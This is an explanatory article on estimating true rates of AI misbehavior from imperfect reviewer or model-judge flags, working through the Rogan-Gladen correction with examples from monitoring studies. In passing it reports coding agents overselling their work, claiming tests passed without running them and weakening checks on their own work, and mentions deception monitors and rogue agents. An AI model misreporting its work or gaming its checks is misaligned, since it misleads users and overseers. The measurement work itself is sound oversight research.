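# Correcting AI Misbehavior Rates for Reviewer Sensitivity and Specificity

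## What reviewers count and how they err

The misbehavior rate of an AI system is the share of its conversations or work sessions in which it shows a defined bad behavior, such as telling a user that tests passed when it never ran them. To estimate this rate, developers and outside researchers draw a random sample of transcripts, which record what the user asked and what the system did and answered. They have reviewers flag the transcripts that show the behavior, then report the flagged share as the rate. But reviewers miss some real cases and flag some transcripts that don't show the behavior. When the behavior is rare, the flagged share can be ten times the true share. Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests. A 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen gave them a simple formula for estimating the share of people who are ill from the share of tests that are positive. The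 same formula works for transcripts if we know how often the reviewers err.

This kind of counting is needed even when a system has been tested before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, point out that controlled test environments leave out much of what happens in real use, and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input. They also say that validated methods for monitoring after release are at an early stage, and that how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring is an open question.

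### The review task

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research lab Transluce examined about 8,600 sessions of coding agents, which are language models that write, run and edit software for a user. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from the lab's own work. Among other behaviors, the lab looked for "overselling", where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports.

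The reviewer was a language model, Claude Opus 5, working from a long written rubric. Under the rubric, the model collects every claim the agent made to the user about what it did or verified, then looks for evidence behind each one. If the agent wrote that the tests pass and the transcript contains no test run, the claim counts as unsupported, even if no test ever failed. A hedge excuses an unsupported claim only if it names the specific gap ("I could not test the browser interface"). The model then answers yes or no on whether the behavior is present, and separately marks severe cases and tough calls.

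OpenAI does something similar on a larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sample user turns uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, freeze a grading prompt for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, have a model apply the prompts, and report the results per 100,000 turns. They say these rates are outputs of fixed measurement procedures that "may be imperfect".

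Transluce labels whole sessions, while the OpenAI graders label only the last assistant turn of each conversation. A long coding session gives an agent many chances to make a false claim, and one is enough for the session to count as bad, so the rate per session is likely to be higher than the rate per turn for the same behavior. The arithmetic below works for either unit, and "transcript" can mean either, as long as the unit stays the same throughout the calculation.

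### Two rates and four outcomes

The true rate, written π, is the share of transcripts in the traffic that contain the misbehavior. Epidemiologists call it the prevalence. The apparent rate, written p, is the share of reviewed transcripts that reviewers flag, rightly or wrongly. A review produces p, but people want to know π.

Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that a reviewer flags a transcript that contains the misbehavior. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that the reviewer passes a transcript that does not contain it. The false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, is the share of clean transcripts that the reviewer flags. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms the same way for medical tests, as probabilities of a test result given the person's true state.

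Suppose reviewers read 10,000 transcripts with a true misbehavior rate of 0.1%, which is well above the rates as low as 0.001% that OpenAI has estimated for some behaviors. The reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. Ten of the transcripts are bad, and the reviewers catch eight of them. The other 9,990 are clean, and the reviewers wrongly flag 1% of those, or about 100.

| | Contains the misbehavior | Clean | Total |
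|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 8 | about 100 | about 108 |
| Reviewer passes it | 2 | about 9,890 | about 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

These are expected counts. A real sample of this size might easily hold seven bad transcripts or thirteen.

The people running the review see only the right-hand column. They know that reviewers flagged 108 of 10,000 transcripts, so their apparent rate is 1.08%, about eleven times the true rate. They can't tell that 8 of those flags are correct and 100 are false unless someone checks the flags against a better label.

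Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of bad transcripts that the reviewer flags, 8 out of 10, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts that the reviewer passes, about 9,890 out of 9,990. Because each rate is calculated within one group, neither changes when bad transcripts become more or less common, as long as the reviewer works the same way.

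Precision, which medical writers call the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the misbehavior. It is calculated from the top row, which combines both columns, so it depends on how common the misbehavior is. In the example it is 8 out of 108, or about 7%. If the same reviewers saw traffic in which 10% of transcripts were bad, they would catch 800 of the 1,000 bad ones and wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 clean ones. Their precision would be 800 out of 890, or about 90%, even though their sensitivity and specificity had not changed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that the probability of a true status given a label is proportional to the probability of the label given that status, times how common the status is.

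OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that read the models' written reasoning and flagged deception in a small share of conversations representative of production traffic. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall, or sensitivity, at 84%. The recall can carry over to live traffic if the monitor errs there as it did on the dataset. The precision carries over only if deceptive conversations are also about as common in the traffic as in the dataset, and there is no general reason to expect that. Calculating the monitor's specificity from its precision and recall also requires the proportion of deceptive conversations in the dataset.

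A complete table of counts is much more useful. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes one for 500 responses that human annotators and a model judge each labeled as safe or unsafe. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses the humans called unsafe, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 43 of the 314 they called safe, a false-positive rate of almost 14%. The paper gives the false-negative rate as 3 out of 500, but the rate that corresponds to sensitivity is 3 out of 186, because only unsafe responses can be missed. Precision also depends on how common unsafe responses are. The judge's precision was 81% on this set, where more than a third of the responses were unsafe, but with the same error rates it would be below 1% on traffic where one response in a thousand is unsafe.

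Overall agreement with humans is a poor substitute for sensitivity and specificity. The reviewers in the running example label 98.98% of transcripts correctly, but a reviewer who never flagged anything would label 99.9% correctly and be useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies what model judges miss in agents that carry out transactions for customers, similarly criticizes earlier studies that report correlation or agreement with human preferences, because these measures show whether a judge ranks answers as a person would but not what it fails to catch.

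### People, models and reference labels

A reviewer may be a person or a language model acting as judge. The same table applies to both, since it requires only a label and some probability that the label is wrong. People make mistakes too, but model judges get most of the attention because they are cheap enough to review everything.

When a person and a model work from the same incomplete record, they can make the same mistake, and then their agreement is no evidence that either is right. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of AI agents handling bank customers' requests, two model judges labeled the episodes in which the agent claimed an action it had not carried out. The author then coded 100 episodes without seeing the judges' labels, and later had to correct nine of those codes because the coding sheet had left out an identity check that the bank's workflow had already run. The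 first version of the judges' prompt omitted the same check.

To say how often reviewers err, one needs something better to compare them with. A reference label is the more trustworthy label, such as the verdict of an expert panel that had time and the full record. A calibration set is a collection of transcripts that have both a reviewer's label and a reference label, and it is where estimates of Se and Sp usually come from. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that humans either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. (They count a correct answer as the "positive" case, so what they call sensitivity corresponds to specificity here, and the other way round.)

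I would not want to lean on that treatment everywhere, and the GPT-5 system card gives a reason for caution.

OpenAI had people check a model that graded factual claims, and the people agreed with the model 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did, so human labels are not necessarily the right reference.

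### What the calculations assume

The calculations start from three assumptions:

1. The reviewed transcripts are a random sample of the traffic whose rate is in question.
2. The behavior has a definition sharp enough that every transcript has a true label, yes or no.
3. Reviewers flag every bad transcript with the same probability, Se, and every clean transcript with the same probability, 1 − Sp.

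Random sampling fails most often because some of the traffic never reaches the sample. Williams and colleagues exclude temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, API traffic, the coding product Codex (except in a separate experiment) and conversations with file attachments, and they say their production estimates best represent the remaining traffic. The choice of traffic can change the measured rate considerably. In Transluce's results, the same kind of judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the lab's own. A few heavy users can also dominate a sample, which then gives less information about users in general than its size suggests. Transluce also measured how often agents weaken the checks on their own work, and one person's sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases.

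A definite true label is harder to get than it seems. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested model judges on answers that were supposed to stick to source documents. The researchers planted a false claim and labeled each answer by whether it repeated that claim, but the judges' task was to find any departure from the sources. The judges flagged many answers that had avoided the planted claim, producing apparent false positives. Human review of 25 of these confirmed no false positives: in 22 the judge had caught another real error, two had a wrong label, and one was unclear. Anyone who computed specificity from those labels would have underestimated it because the labels and the judges used different definitions of an error.

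Even with an agreed definition, some transcripts are borderline. Transluce's rubric describes an agent that listed a new navigation link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. The agent had written the link into the code and the deployment had succeeded, so the claim had some basis, and Transluce expects repeated judgments of this case to differ. Calling such a transcript bad or clean is partly a convention. Another of the rubric's conventions is to count a false claim even if the agent corrects it three turns later. A team that used different conventions would be measuring a different π, and correcting for reviewer error would not reconcile the two results.

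Equal error rates are the least realistic of the three. Transluce found lies of omission harder to catch than active misbehavior, since the judge must check the whole transcript to establish that something is missing. In *SARSteer*, all 43 of the judge's false positives were responses in which the model clearly refused and then went on to related but harmless material, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous.

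The arithmetic can still work with some variation of this kind, because it uses only the average error rates among bad and among clean transcripts. Suppose half the bad transcripts contain blatant false claims, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and half contain omissions, which they catch 65% of the time. The average sensitivity is 0.80, as in the running example, so the table is the same. If omissions later make up 80% of the bad transcripts, the average falls to 0.71 even though reviewers catch each kind as often as before. An average from a calibration set is therefore safe to use only when its mix of cases resembles the mix in the traffic. Where the mix differs and the error rates differ with it, Edwards and colleagues let sensitivity and specificity vary by group. For transcripts, this means a separate table for each kind of case.

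## Why false positives dominate when misbehavior is rare

Given an average sensitivity and specificity, it is easy to work out what share of transcripts reviewers will flag at any true rate. Take N reviewed transcripts. Of these, π·N contain the misbehavior, and reviewers flag a fraction Se of them. The remaining (1 − π)·N are clean, and reviewers flag a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by N gives the expected apparent rate:

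p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

In the running example this is 0.80 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01079, which matches the 108 flags counted earlier. Collecting the terms that contain π turns the equation into a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·π

The line starts at 1 − Sp, the share of transcripts reviewers would flag if the system never misbehaved. Statisticians call its slope, Se + Sp − 1, Youden's J. Here p = 0.01 + 0.79π. Replacing one clean transcript with a bad one raises the expected number of flags by 0.79, because it adds a 0.80 chance of a correct flag and removes a 0.01 chance of a false one. Lee and colleagues derive the same line for the share of answers that a model judge marks correct.

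### Missed cases and false flags

Imperfect sensitivity reduces the number of true flags by the same proportion however rare the misbehavior is. Reviewers who catch 80% of bad transcripts miss 20% of them whether misbehavior occurs in one transcript in ten or one in ten thousand. False flags come from clean transcripts, and when misbehavior is rare, nearly all transcripts are clean. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of clean transcripts and the true rate of misbehavior falls from 1% to 0.01%, the expected number of false flags in 10,000 transcripts rises slightly, from 99 to just under 100.

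Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this. Every day the company samples content that users saw, has a language model label it against a written policy, and estimates what share of views went to violating content. In the notation used here, their formula for the relative error of the raw count is:

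(p − π)/π = (1 − Sp)/π − (2 − Se − Sp)

As π gets smaller, the first term on the right grows without limit. The subtracted term, which accounts for missed cases, stays the same and can never exceed 100% of the true rate. In the running example the error is 10 − 0.21 = 9.79, so the raw count is 979% too high. Dobi and colleagues give a much milder case, with a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.90. Even there, about half the flags are false and the raw count is 90% too high.

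Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling prompts to keep false positives as low as possible while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. It also treats a sudden rise in a rare category as suspect until it has relabeled the same sample and experts have reviewed the flagged items that count most. Most of the false positives they find are borderline under the policy, so a raw count inflated by them still provides some information about what users saw, though it doesn't measure the rate that the policy defines.

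### The same reviewers at four true rates

The table applies the running example's reviewers to traffic with four different true rates.

| True rate | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Apparent rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 8.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 1.79% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 100 | 1.079% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | about 100 | 1.008% | 0.8% |

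The true rates in the bottom two rows differ tenfold, but the apparent rates differ by only about seven flags per 10,000. Chance alone moves the number of flags up or down by about ten between samples of that size. A developer who eliminated nine tenths of the misbehavior would probably see no noticeable change in the raw count, or might see it go up.

A larger sample helps, but to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 320,000 transcripts from before the fix and as many from after it. The reviewers would also have to err at exactly the same rate in both periods. If their specificity rose from 99.00% to 99.07%, perhaps because someone reworded the grading prompt, the apparent rate would fall by the same amount with no change in the system's behavior. Reviewing more transcripts would not show whether the fix or the change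 in specificity caused the drop.

This is also how a reviewer with 99% accuracy can produce a count made up mostly of false positives. When nearly all transcripts are clean, accuracy is almost equal to specificity. The 1% error rate is large compared with the 0.1% of transcripts that are bad. Even with perfect sensitivity, only about ten flags out of 110 would be correct.

Psychologists use the term base-rate fallacy for judging how likely something is without considering how common it is. False positives can outnumber true positives even when the misbehavior isn't very rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, gives the example of a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity when 8% of queries are malicious. Out of 100 queries, it flags about seven malicious ones and nine benign ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

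Other fields have known about this problem for decades. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen called the frequency of positive tests a "bad estimate" of how common a disease is. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful intrusion detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that people in the field still had no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

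### Where the two errors cancel

The raw count isn't always too high. In the 10% row above it is too low, because the reviewers miss 200 bad transcripts and wrongly flag only 90 clean ones. Somewhere between 1% and 10% the two errors must balance. They do so when the number of missed cases equals the number of false flags:

(1 − Se)·π = (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the cancellation point:

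π = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp)

In the running example, missed and wrongly flagged transcripts balance when the misbehavior rate is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. At that rate, 476 of 10,000 transcripts are bad. Reviewers miss 95 of them and wrongly flag 95 clean ones, so the number of flags is still 476. The raw count is too high when the misbehavior rate is below 4.8% and too low when it is above.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the same point with a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. They find that its raw score is right when 75% of the answers are correct. The formula gives the same result. If the judge's task is to flag wrong answers, its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.90, so the cancellation point is 0.10/0.40, or 25% wrong answers.

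Precision equals sensitivity at the cancellation point, so when the two are close, the errors nearly cancel. OpenAI's deception monitor had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84% on its test dataset, so a raw count there would have been only about 4% too high.

The cancellation point depends only on the ratio between the two error rates, so better reviewers do not necessarily have a lower one. Reviewers who miss 2% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag 0.1% of clean ones make each error a tenth as often as those in the running example, but their cancellation point is still 4.8%. At a true rate of 0.1%, their raw count would be about twice the true count, compared with eleven times in the running example. For reviewers who miss 20% of bad transcripts, the errors would cancel at a true rate of 0.1% only if the false-positive rate were 0.02%. So for most rare behaviors, it is reasonable to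 expect the raw count to be too high unless there is good evidence of a tiny false-positive rate.

### How specific the reviewers have to be

A modest standard for a count is that at least half the flags should be correct. False flags equal correct ones when (1 − Sp)(1 − π) = Se·π, which gives the required specificity:

Sp = 1 − Se·π/(1 − π)

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% produces as many false positives as true positives when its specificity is 91.1% at a true misbehavior rate of 10%, 99.19% at 1%, 99.92% at 0.1% and 99.992% at 0.01%. Keeping the two equal requires a roughly tenfold drop in the false-positive rate for each tenfold drop in the true rate.

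Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives a more general version while studying the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offense before trial. He uses the likelihood ratio, Se/(1 − Sp), which measures how much more often a reviewer flags a bad case than a clean one. For a fraction α of the flags to be correct, the ratio must be at least:

α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

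For half of the flags to be correct, the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate must be 99 when the true misbehavior rate is 1%, and 999 when it is 0.1%. The reviewers in the running example have a ratio of 80. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 100, so nearly all of the improvement needed to reach 999 has to come from a lower false positive rate.

Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio at every threshold unchanged. Calibrating a model judge's suspicion scores this way therefore won't help it tell bad transcripts from clean ones. A stricter threshold can lower the false-positive rate, but only up to a point, and it misses more cases. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if some fraction of clean cases receives the highest possible score, no threshold that flags anything can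 have a lower false-positive rate than that fraction. If a judge scores transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to one clean transcript in 200, its specificity can't exceed 99.5%, well below the 99.92% needed at a true rate of 0.1%.

The running example's 1% false-positive rate is optimistic for some measured judges. *StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of AI agents that go rogue in the middle of a task, reports a model judge with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. About 60% of the judge's flags are correct on the test set, where 8.1% of the runs are rogue. The paper calls that rate realistic, but this depends on the deployment. If the true rate were 0.1% and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct, and the apparent rate of rogue runs would be 5.7%.

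*HALLMARK* (2026) reports an even weaker result for language models that verify citations. If 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. Two DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of the bad citations, but their precision is even lower, below 3%, because they raise many more false alarms.

Some graders may have very low false-positive rates. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs on a realistic mix of conversations would not violate its harassment policy, which implies a violation rate of 0.0466%. For any reviewer who does better than chance, the expected apparent rate is at least the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp. If OpenAI's figure is a raw flagged share, its grader must therefore have a false-positive rate of about 0.05% or less on that traffic. Specificity this high is plausible when most conversations are nowhere near violating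 the policy. But we can't tell from the figure how many of the flags are correct, because a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.0466% would produce the same figure if no output violated the policy.

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than real traffic does, since a benchmark with ten bad cases in 10,000 would be a wasteful way to measure sensitivity. The higher share raises precision, and with it F1, a widely used score that averages precision and sensitivity. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* concludes that F1 on a benchmark is a poor guide to behavior in deployment.

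F1 scores can favor the wrong reviewer when misbehavior is rare. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer on one policy area. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.2 points above the human on F1 and GPT-5.4 scored 3.8 points below, so Gemini looks better on that measure. Gemini's sensitivity was 12 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but its false-positive rate was also 6 points higher. If those gaps held on traffic with a true rate of 0.1%, Gemini would produce about one more correct flag than GPT-5.4 per 10,000 items, and about 600 more false ones.

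*HALLMARK* notes that the tool with the higher likelihood ratio (detection rate divided by false-positive rate) has the higher precision at every true rate of misbehavior, as long as the tools' error rates stay the same. The precision itself depends on the true rate, so it still has to be calculated for the traffic in question.

Benchmarks may also have too few clean cases to establish the specificity that rare behaviors require. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to detect security problems in its employees' sessions with AI agents. The system raised no false alarms on 260 benign benchmark tasks, but a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have about a 7% chance of doing the same. Uber processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, so a 1% rate would mean at least 100 false alarms daily.

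In production, Uber's analysts labeled 49% of the alerts false positives, 34% true positives, and 17% real but harmless, mostly activity by the company's own security testers. Precision on the benchmark was perfect, but the gap is smaller than it looks because many of the false positives were cautious referrals of long, complicated sessions that an analyst then cleared. Even so, the benchmark result alone would have been a poor guide to what was in the analysts' queue.

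### A corpus of AI incidents

A study of AI security incidents shows how far a raw count can be from the true number. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, lists the ten most important risks in applications built on language models, based largely on a vote of practitioners. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the vote with records of real incidents. They collected reports from public databases and had three language models sort them into 20 risk categories, which gave 6,639 labeled records. A human reviewer then adjudicated 1,200 of these, recording his own label before seeing the models' votes.

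In the prompt injection category, which covers attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, 93% of the labels were correct. Only 13% were correct in the category for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that AI applications use to store and search text. Treating the number of labels in that category as the number of incidents would have meant counting mostly records that didn't belong there.

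A classifier can have a precision of 13% even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 6,639 records belonged to the category and the classifier found 16 of them. At 13% precision, it would have labeled about 123 records, 107 of them wrongly. That would be a false-positive rate of 1.6% among the 6,619 records outside the category.

Lambros and Wilson more specifically attribute the result to the models confusing this category with similar ones, especially the deliberate poisoning of a model's data. The two explanations are compatible, because a narrow category has few genuine cases to outnumber those mislabeled from similar categories. But the study did not separate the effect of rarity from that of an unclear definition, so it is better evidence that precision can vary enormously within one labeling exercise than that rarity alone caused the worst result.

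The 13% is uncertain. The sole reviewer was one of the study's authors, and he overruled the models' consensus on 553 of the 1,200 records, so a second reviewer might well have produced different precision figures. The study has not been peer-reviewed. It also reports that the base classifier never answered "out of scope", although about 38% of the adjudicated records belonged in none of the categories, so the classifier put each of those records in a category where it didn't belong. When the authors combined the incident data with the expert vote, they ranked vector and embedding weaknesses by the vote alone, because they could not estimate how many of the real cases the classifier had missed.

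## The Rogan-Gladen correction

A review team knows the apparent rate and wants the true one, so it has to solve the straight-line equation from the previous section for π:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·π

Moving 1 − Sp to the left-hand side leaves:

p + Sp − 1 = (Se + Sp − 1)·π

As long as Se + Sp − 1 isn't zero, dividing both sides by it gives the true rate:

π = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Edwards and colleagues call it a plug-in estimator because the user plugs in the flagged share of the sample and the available values of sensitivity and specificity.

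### Subtracting false flags and dividing by J

The numerator is the apparent rate minus the false-flag rate expected if every transcript were clean. In the running example, this removes about 100 of the 108 flags and leaves a surplus of 8. Replacing a clean transcript with a bad one adds 0.79 flags on average, so a surplus of 8 corresponds to 8/0.79, or about 10 bad transcripts. The corrected rate is 0.10%, the same as the true rate.

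The subtraction removes slightly too much, because it takes away the false flags expected from 10,000 clean transcripts when only 9,990 are clean. Dividing by J (0.79) instead of Se (0.80, the share of bad transcripts the reviewers catch) makes up for this.

The difference is tiny here, but it can be large when reviewers make many errors. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes how the job-search company used a language model to classify about 4,000 records. The company wanted to know what share of its poor job recommendations involving work experience it could fix with information its system could already represent. The model's labels gave a share of 56.4%. Human review of about 100 records gave a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%, so J was 0.513 and the corrected share was 66.6%. Dividing by the sensitivity instead of J would have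 given about 47%, which is further from the corrected share than the uncorrected 56.4%.

Indeed also derives a rule for the direction of the correction. The corrected rate is higher than the apparent rate when p is above (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), and lower when p is below it. This threshold is the cancellation point from the previous section, but a team can compare it with p, which it knows, instead of the unknown π. The threshold is about 46% for Indeed's classifier, and the apparent rate was above that, so the correction raised the estimate. For the reviewers in the running example, the threshold is 4.8%, so the correction lowers any apparent rate below that.

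The apparent rate can be a weighted estimate. Edwards and colleagues estimate how common HIV was among pregnant participants in an East African health study. Of the 225 who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) were positive, and the correction reduces this rate to 2.4%. Another 19 participants refused the test, and they differed from those tested in age, education and other ways, so the researchers weighted the test results to make the tested group resemble everyone in the study. Weighting raised the apparent rate to 5.4% and the corrected rate to 2.5%.

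A team that samples some kinds of traffic more heavily than others can weight its results first and then apply the correction, provided that reviewers have the same sensitivity and specificity for every kind of traffic.

### From medical surveys to model judges

Statisticians were studying the problem well before 1978. In *Misclassification in 2 x 2 Tables* (1954), Irwin Bross asked what happens to the usual significance tests when some people are put in the wrong category. One of his examples resembles the use of model judges today. A large mental health survey can't obtain a psychiatric diagnosis for every respondent, so researchers might build a questionnaire scale using a subsample of known cases and then classify everyone by their score. Bross expected this procedure to produce both false positives and false negatives.

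J was already in use as a multiplier by 1968, when Gullen, Bearman and Johnson published *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*. They gave a formula, which they credited to Rubin and co-workers, in which the difference between two groups' apparent disease rates equals the true difference times J, or one minus the sum of the two error rates. For two systems with true misbehavior rates of 1% and 0.1%, the reviewers in the running example produce apparent rates of 1.79% and 1.079%. The difference is 0.711 percentage points, which is 0.79 times the true difference of 0.9 points.

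Subtracting one system's flag rate from the other's cancels the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, so a team that only wants the difference between their misbehavior rates needs to know J but not Se and Sp separately. This works only if the reviewer's error rates are the same for both systems, just as they had to be the same before and after a fix.

Gullen and colleagues suggested that researchers who knew the error rates could calculate the true rates from the apparent ones. They also proposed estimating these error rates by applying a more intensive method to a subsample, which is what a calibration set does. Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the correction its current form and name. The paper also discussed the minimal criteria a process must meet to count as a test.

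Machine learning has its own name for the formula. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, wanted to estimate totals such as the number of news articles about terrorism each month. He called the method "adjusted count" and wrote it in numbers of items:

estimated positives = (flagged items − false-positive rate × all items)/(true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

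The true-positive rate is the sensitivity, so the denominator is again J. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-Commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring* notes that other authors derived the adjusted count before Forman.

Forman tested the correction on 21 text-classification tasks. When he trained the classifier on more positive examples, the adjusted count approached the true share of 20%, while the raw count did not. With only ten positive training examples, both were too low.

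He also warned against two shortcuts. One is to set the classifier's threshold so that false positives and missed cases balance, which fails because a given threshold balances them at only one true rate. The other is to add up the classifier's estimated probabilities instead of counting its yes-or-no answers. Those probabilities depend on how common positive cases were in the calibration data, so the sum becomes inaccurate when the true rate changes. Confidence percentages from a model judge have the same problem.

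Lee and colleagues brought the correction to model judges in a paper that circulated in 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says researchers had recently used such corrections mainly in medicine, such as to estimate how common COVID-19 was.

Lee and colleagues' published code treats a correct answer as the positive case, so anyone applying it to misbehavior needs to check what each symbol refers to. The reviewers in the running example pass 98.92% of transcripts. Using that share as p and exchanging sensitivity and specificity gives (0.9892 + 0.80 − 1)/0.79, or 99.9% clean transcripts, the same result as before. Exchanging sensitivity and specificity but leaving p as the flagged share would give a misbehavior rate of minus 24%.

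### When the estimator is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repeated samples equals the true value. The share of flags in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of p. If Se and Sp are known, the correction subtracts one constant from that share and divides by another, so the corrected rate is an unbiased estimate of π at any sample size. This holds when the error rates are known, they are the same for every item in a class, and Se + Sp is not equal to 1 (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021, *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias*).

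This also requires leaving negative estimates unchanged. Forman, like Lee and colleagues, replaces them with zero, which removes the low estimates that would have balanced the high ones.

In practice, teams estimate Se and Sp from a calibration set, and the corrected rate is then only approximately unbiased. The denominator now varies by chance, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Lee and colleagues derive an approximation for the resulting bias. In the notation used here, with m₁ bad and m₀ clean transcripts in the calibration set, it is:

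bias ≈ [π·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − π)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]/J²

With 100 bad and 100 clean calibration transcripts, the corrected rate in the running example would average about 0.084% instead of 0.1%. Increasing the clean transcripts to 1,000 would bring the average to about 0.099%. The number of clean transcripts matters more because π is so small that the first term is close to zero. Even the larger bias is small compared with the random error of a single estimate.

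An example from Kloos and colleagues shows that a nearly unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. Half the items belong to the class of interest, and a poor classifier has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6, so the uncorrected share is 5 percentage points too high. Correcting it with error rates estimated from 1,000 labeled items reduces the bias to about 0.03 points, but individual estimates are still typically 5 points too high or too low.

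### When J is zero or negative

J is zero when reviewers flag bad and clean transcripts equally often. Someone who flags a random 5% of transcripts without reading them has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.95. The expected apparent rate is 5% however often the system misbehaves, so the flags contain no information about π and no formula could recover it. The same is true of a reviewer who flags everything or nothing. The correction's denominator and expected numerator are both zero in these cases. A reviewer's J could also be zero if they react to something unrelated to the misbehavior, such as the length of the transcript.

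When J is negative, reviewers flag a higher share of clean transcripts than of bad ones. Suppose a judge looking for overselling flags any transcript in which the agent admits leaving something untested. Honest agents admit this more often, so the judge might flag 80% of clean transcripts and only 10% of bad ones. J would then be 0.10 + 0.20 − 1 = −0.70. If 10% of transcripts were bad, the apparent rate would be 73%, and it would fall as the true rate rose.

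Edwards and colleagues report that Rogan and Gladen reserved the word "test" for processes that do better than chance, so they would not have called this judge a test. But the correction still works here, giving (0.73 − 0.80)/(−0.70), or 10%. It works because, as Forman explains, reversing all the classifier's answers and deriving the formula again leads to the same equation.

If J is clearly negative, a team should still look for a mistake before using the result. Someone may have reversed the labels, or the judge may have misread the rubric. If J is only slightly below zero, the reviewers may be guessing.

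### What the correction leaves alone

The correction adjusts the estimated total but doesn't change individual labels. In the running example, it shows that about 8 of the 108 flags are probably right and that reviewers probably missed two bad transcripts among the 9,892 they passed, but not which ones. Statisticians and epidemiologists designed such methods to estimate the size of each class "without identifying which individual items are misclassified" (Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman, 2017, *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases*).

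This is enough for reporting a rate or tracking it over time. A developer who wants to study examples of the misbehavior, or to act against the users involved, still needs someone to reread the flagged transcripts. Finding the two missed cases would require searching nearly the whole sample.

The correction also leaves the order of several systems unchanged if it uses the same error rates for all of them and J is positive, because a higher apparent rate then gives a higher corrected rate. Lee and colleagues tested how well the correction ranks systems, using six chat models ranked by how often people preferred their answers. They repeatedly set aside a random 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates, then checked whether the ranking on the remaining data matched the one from the human votes.

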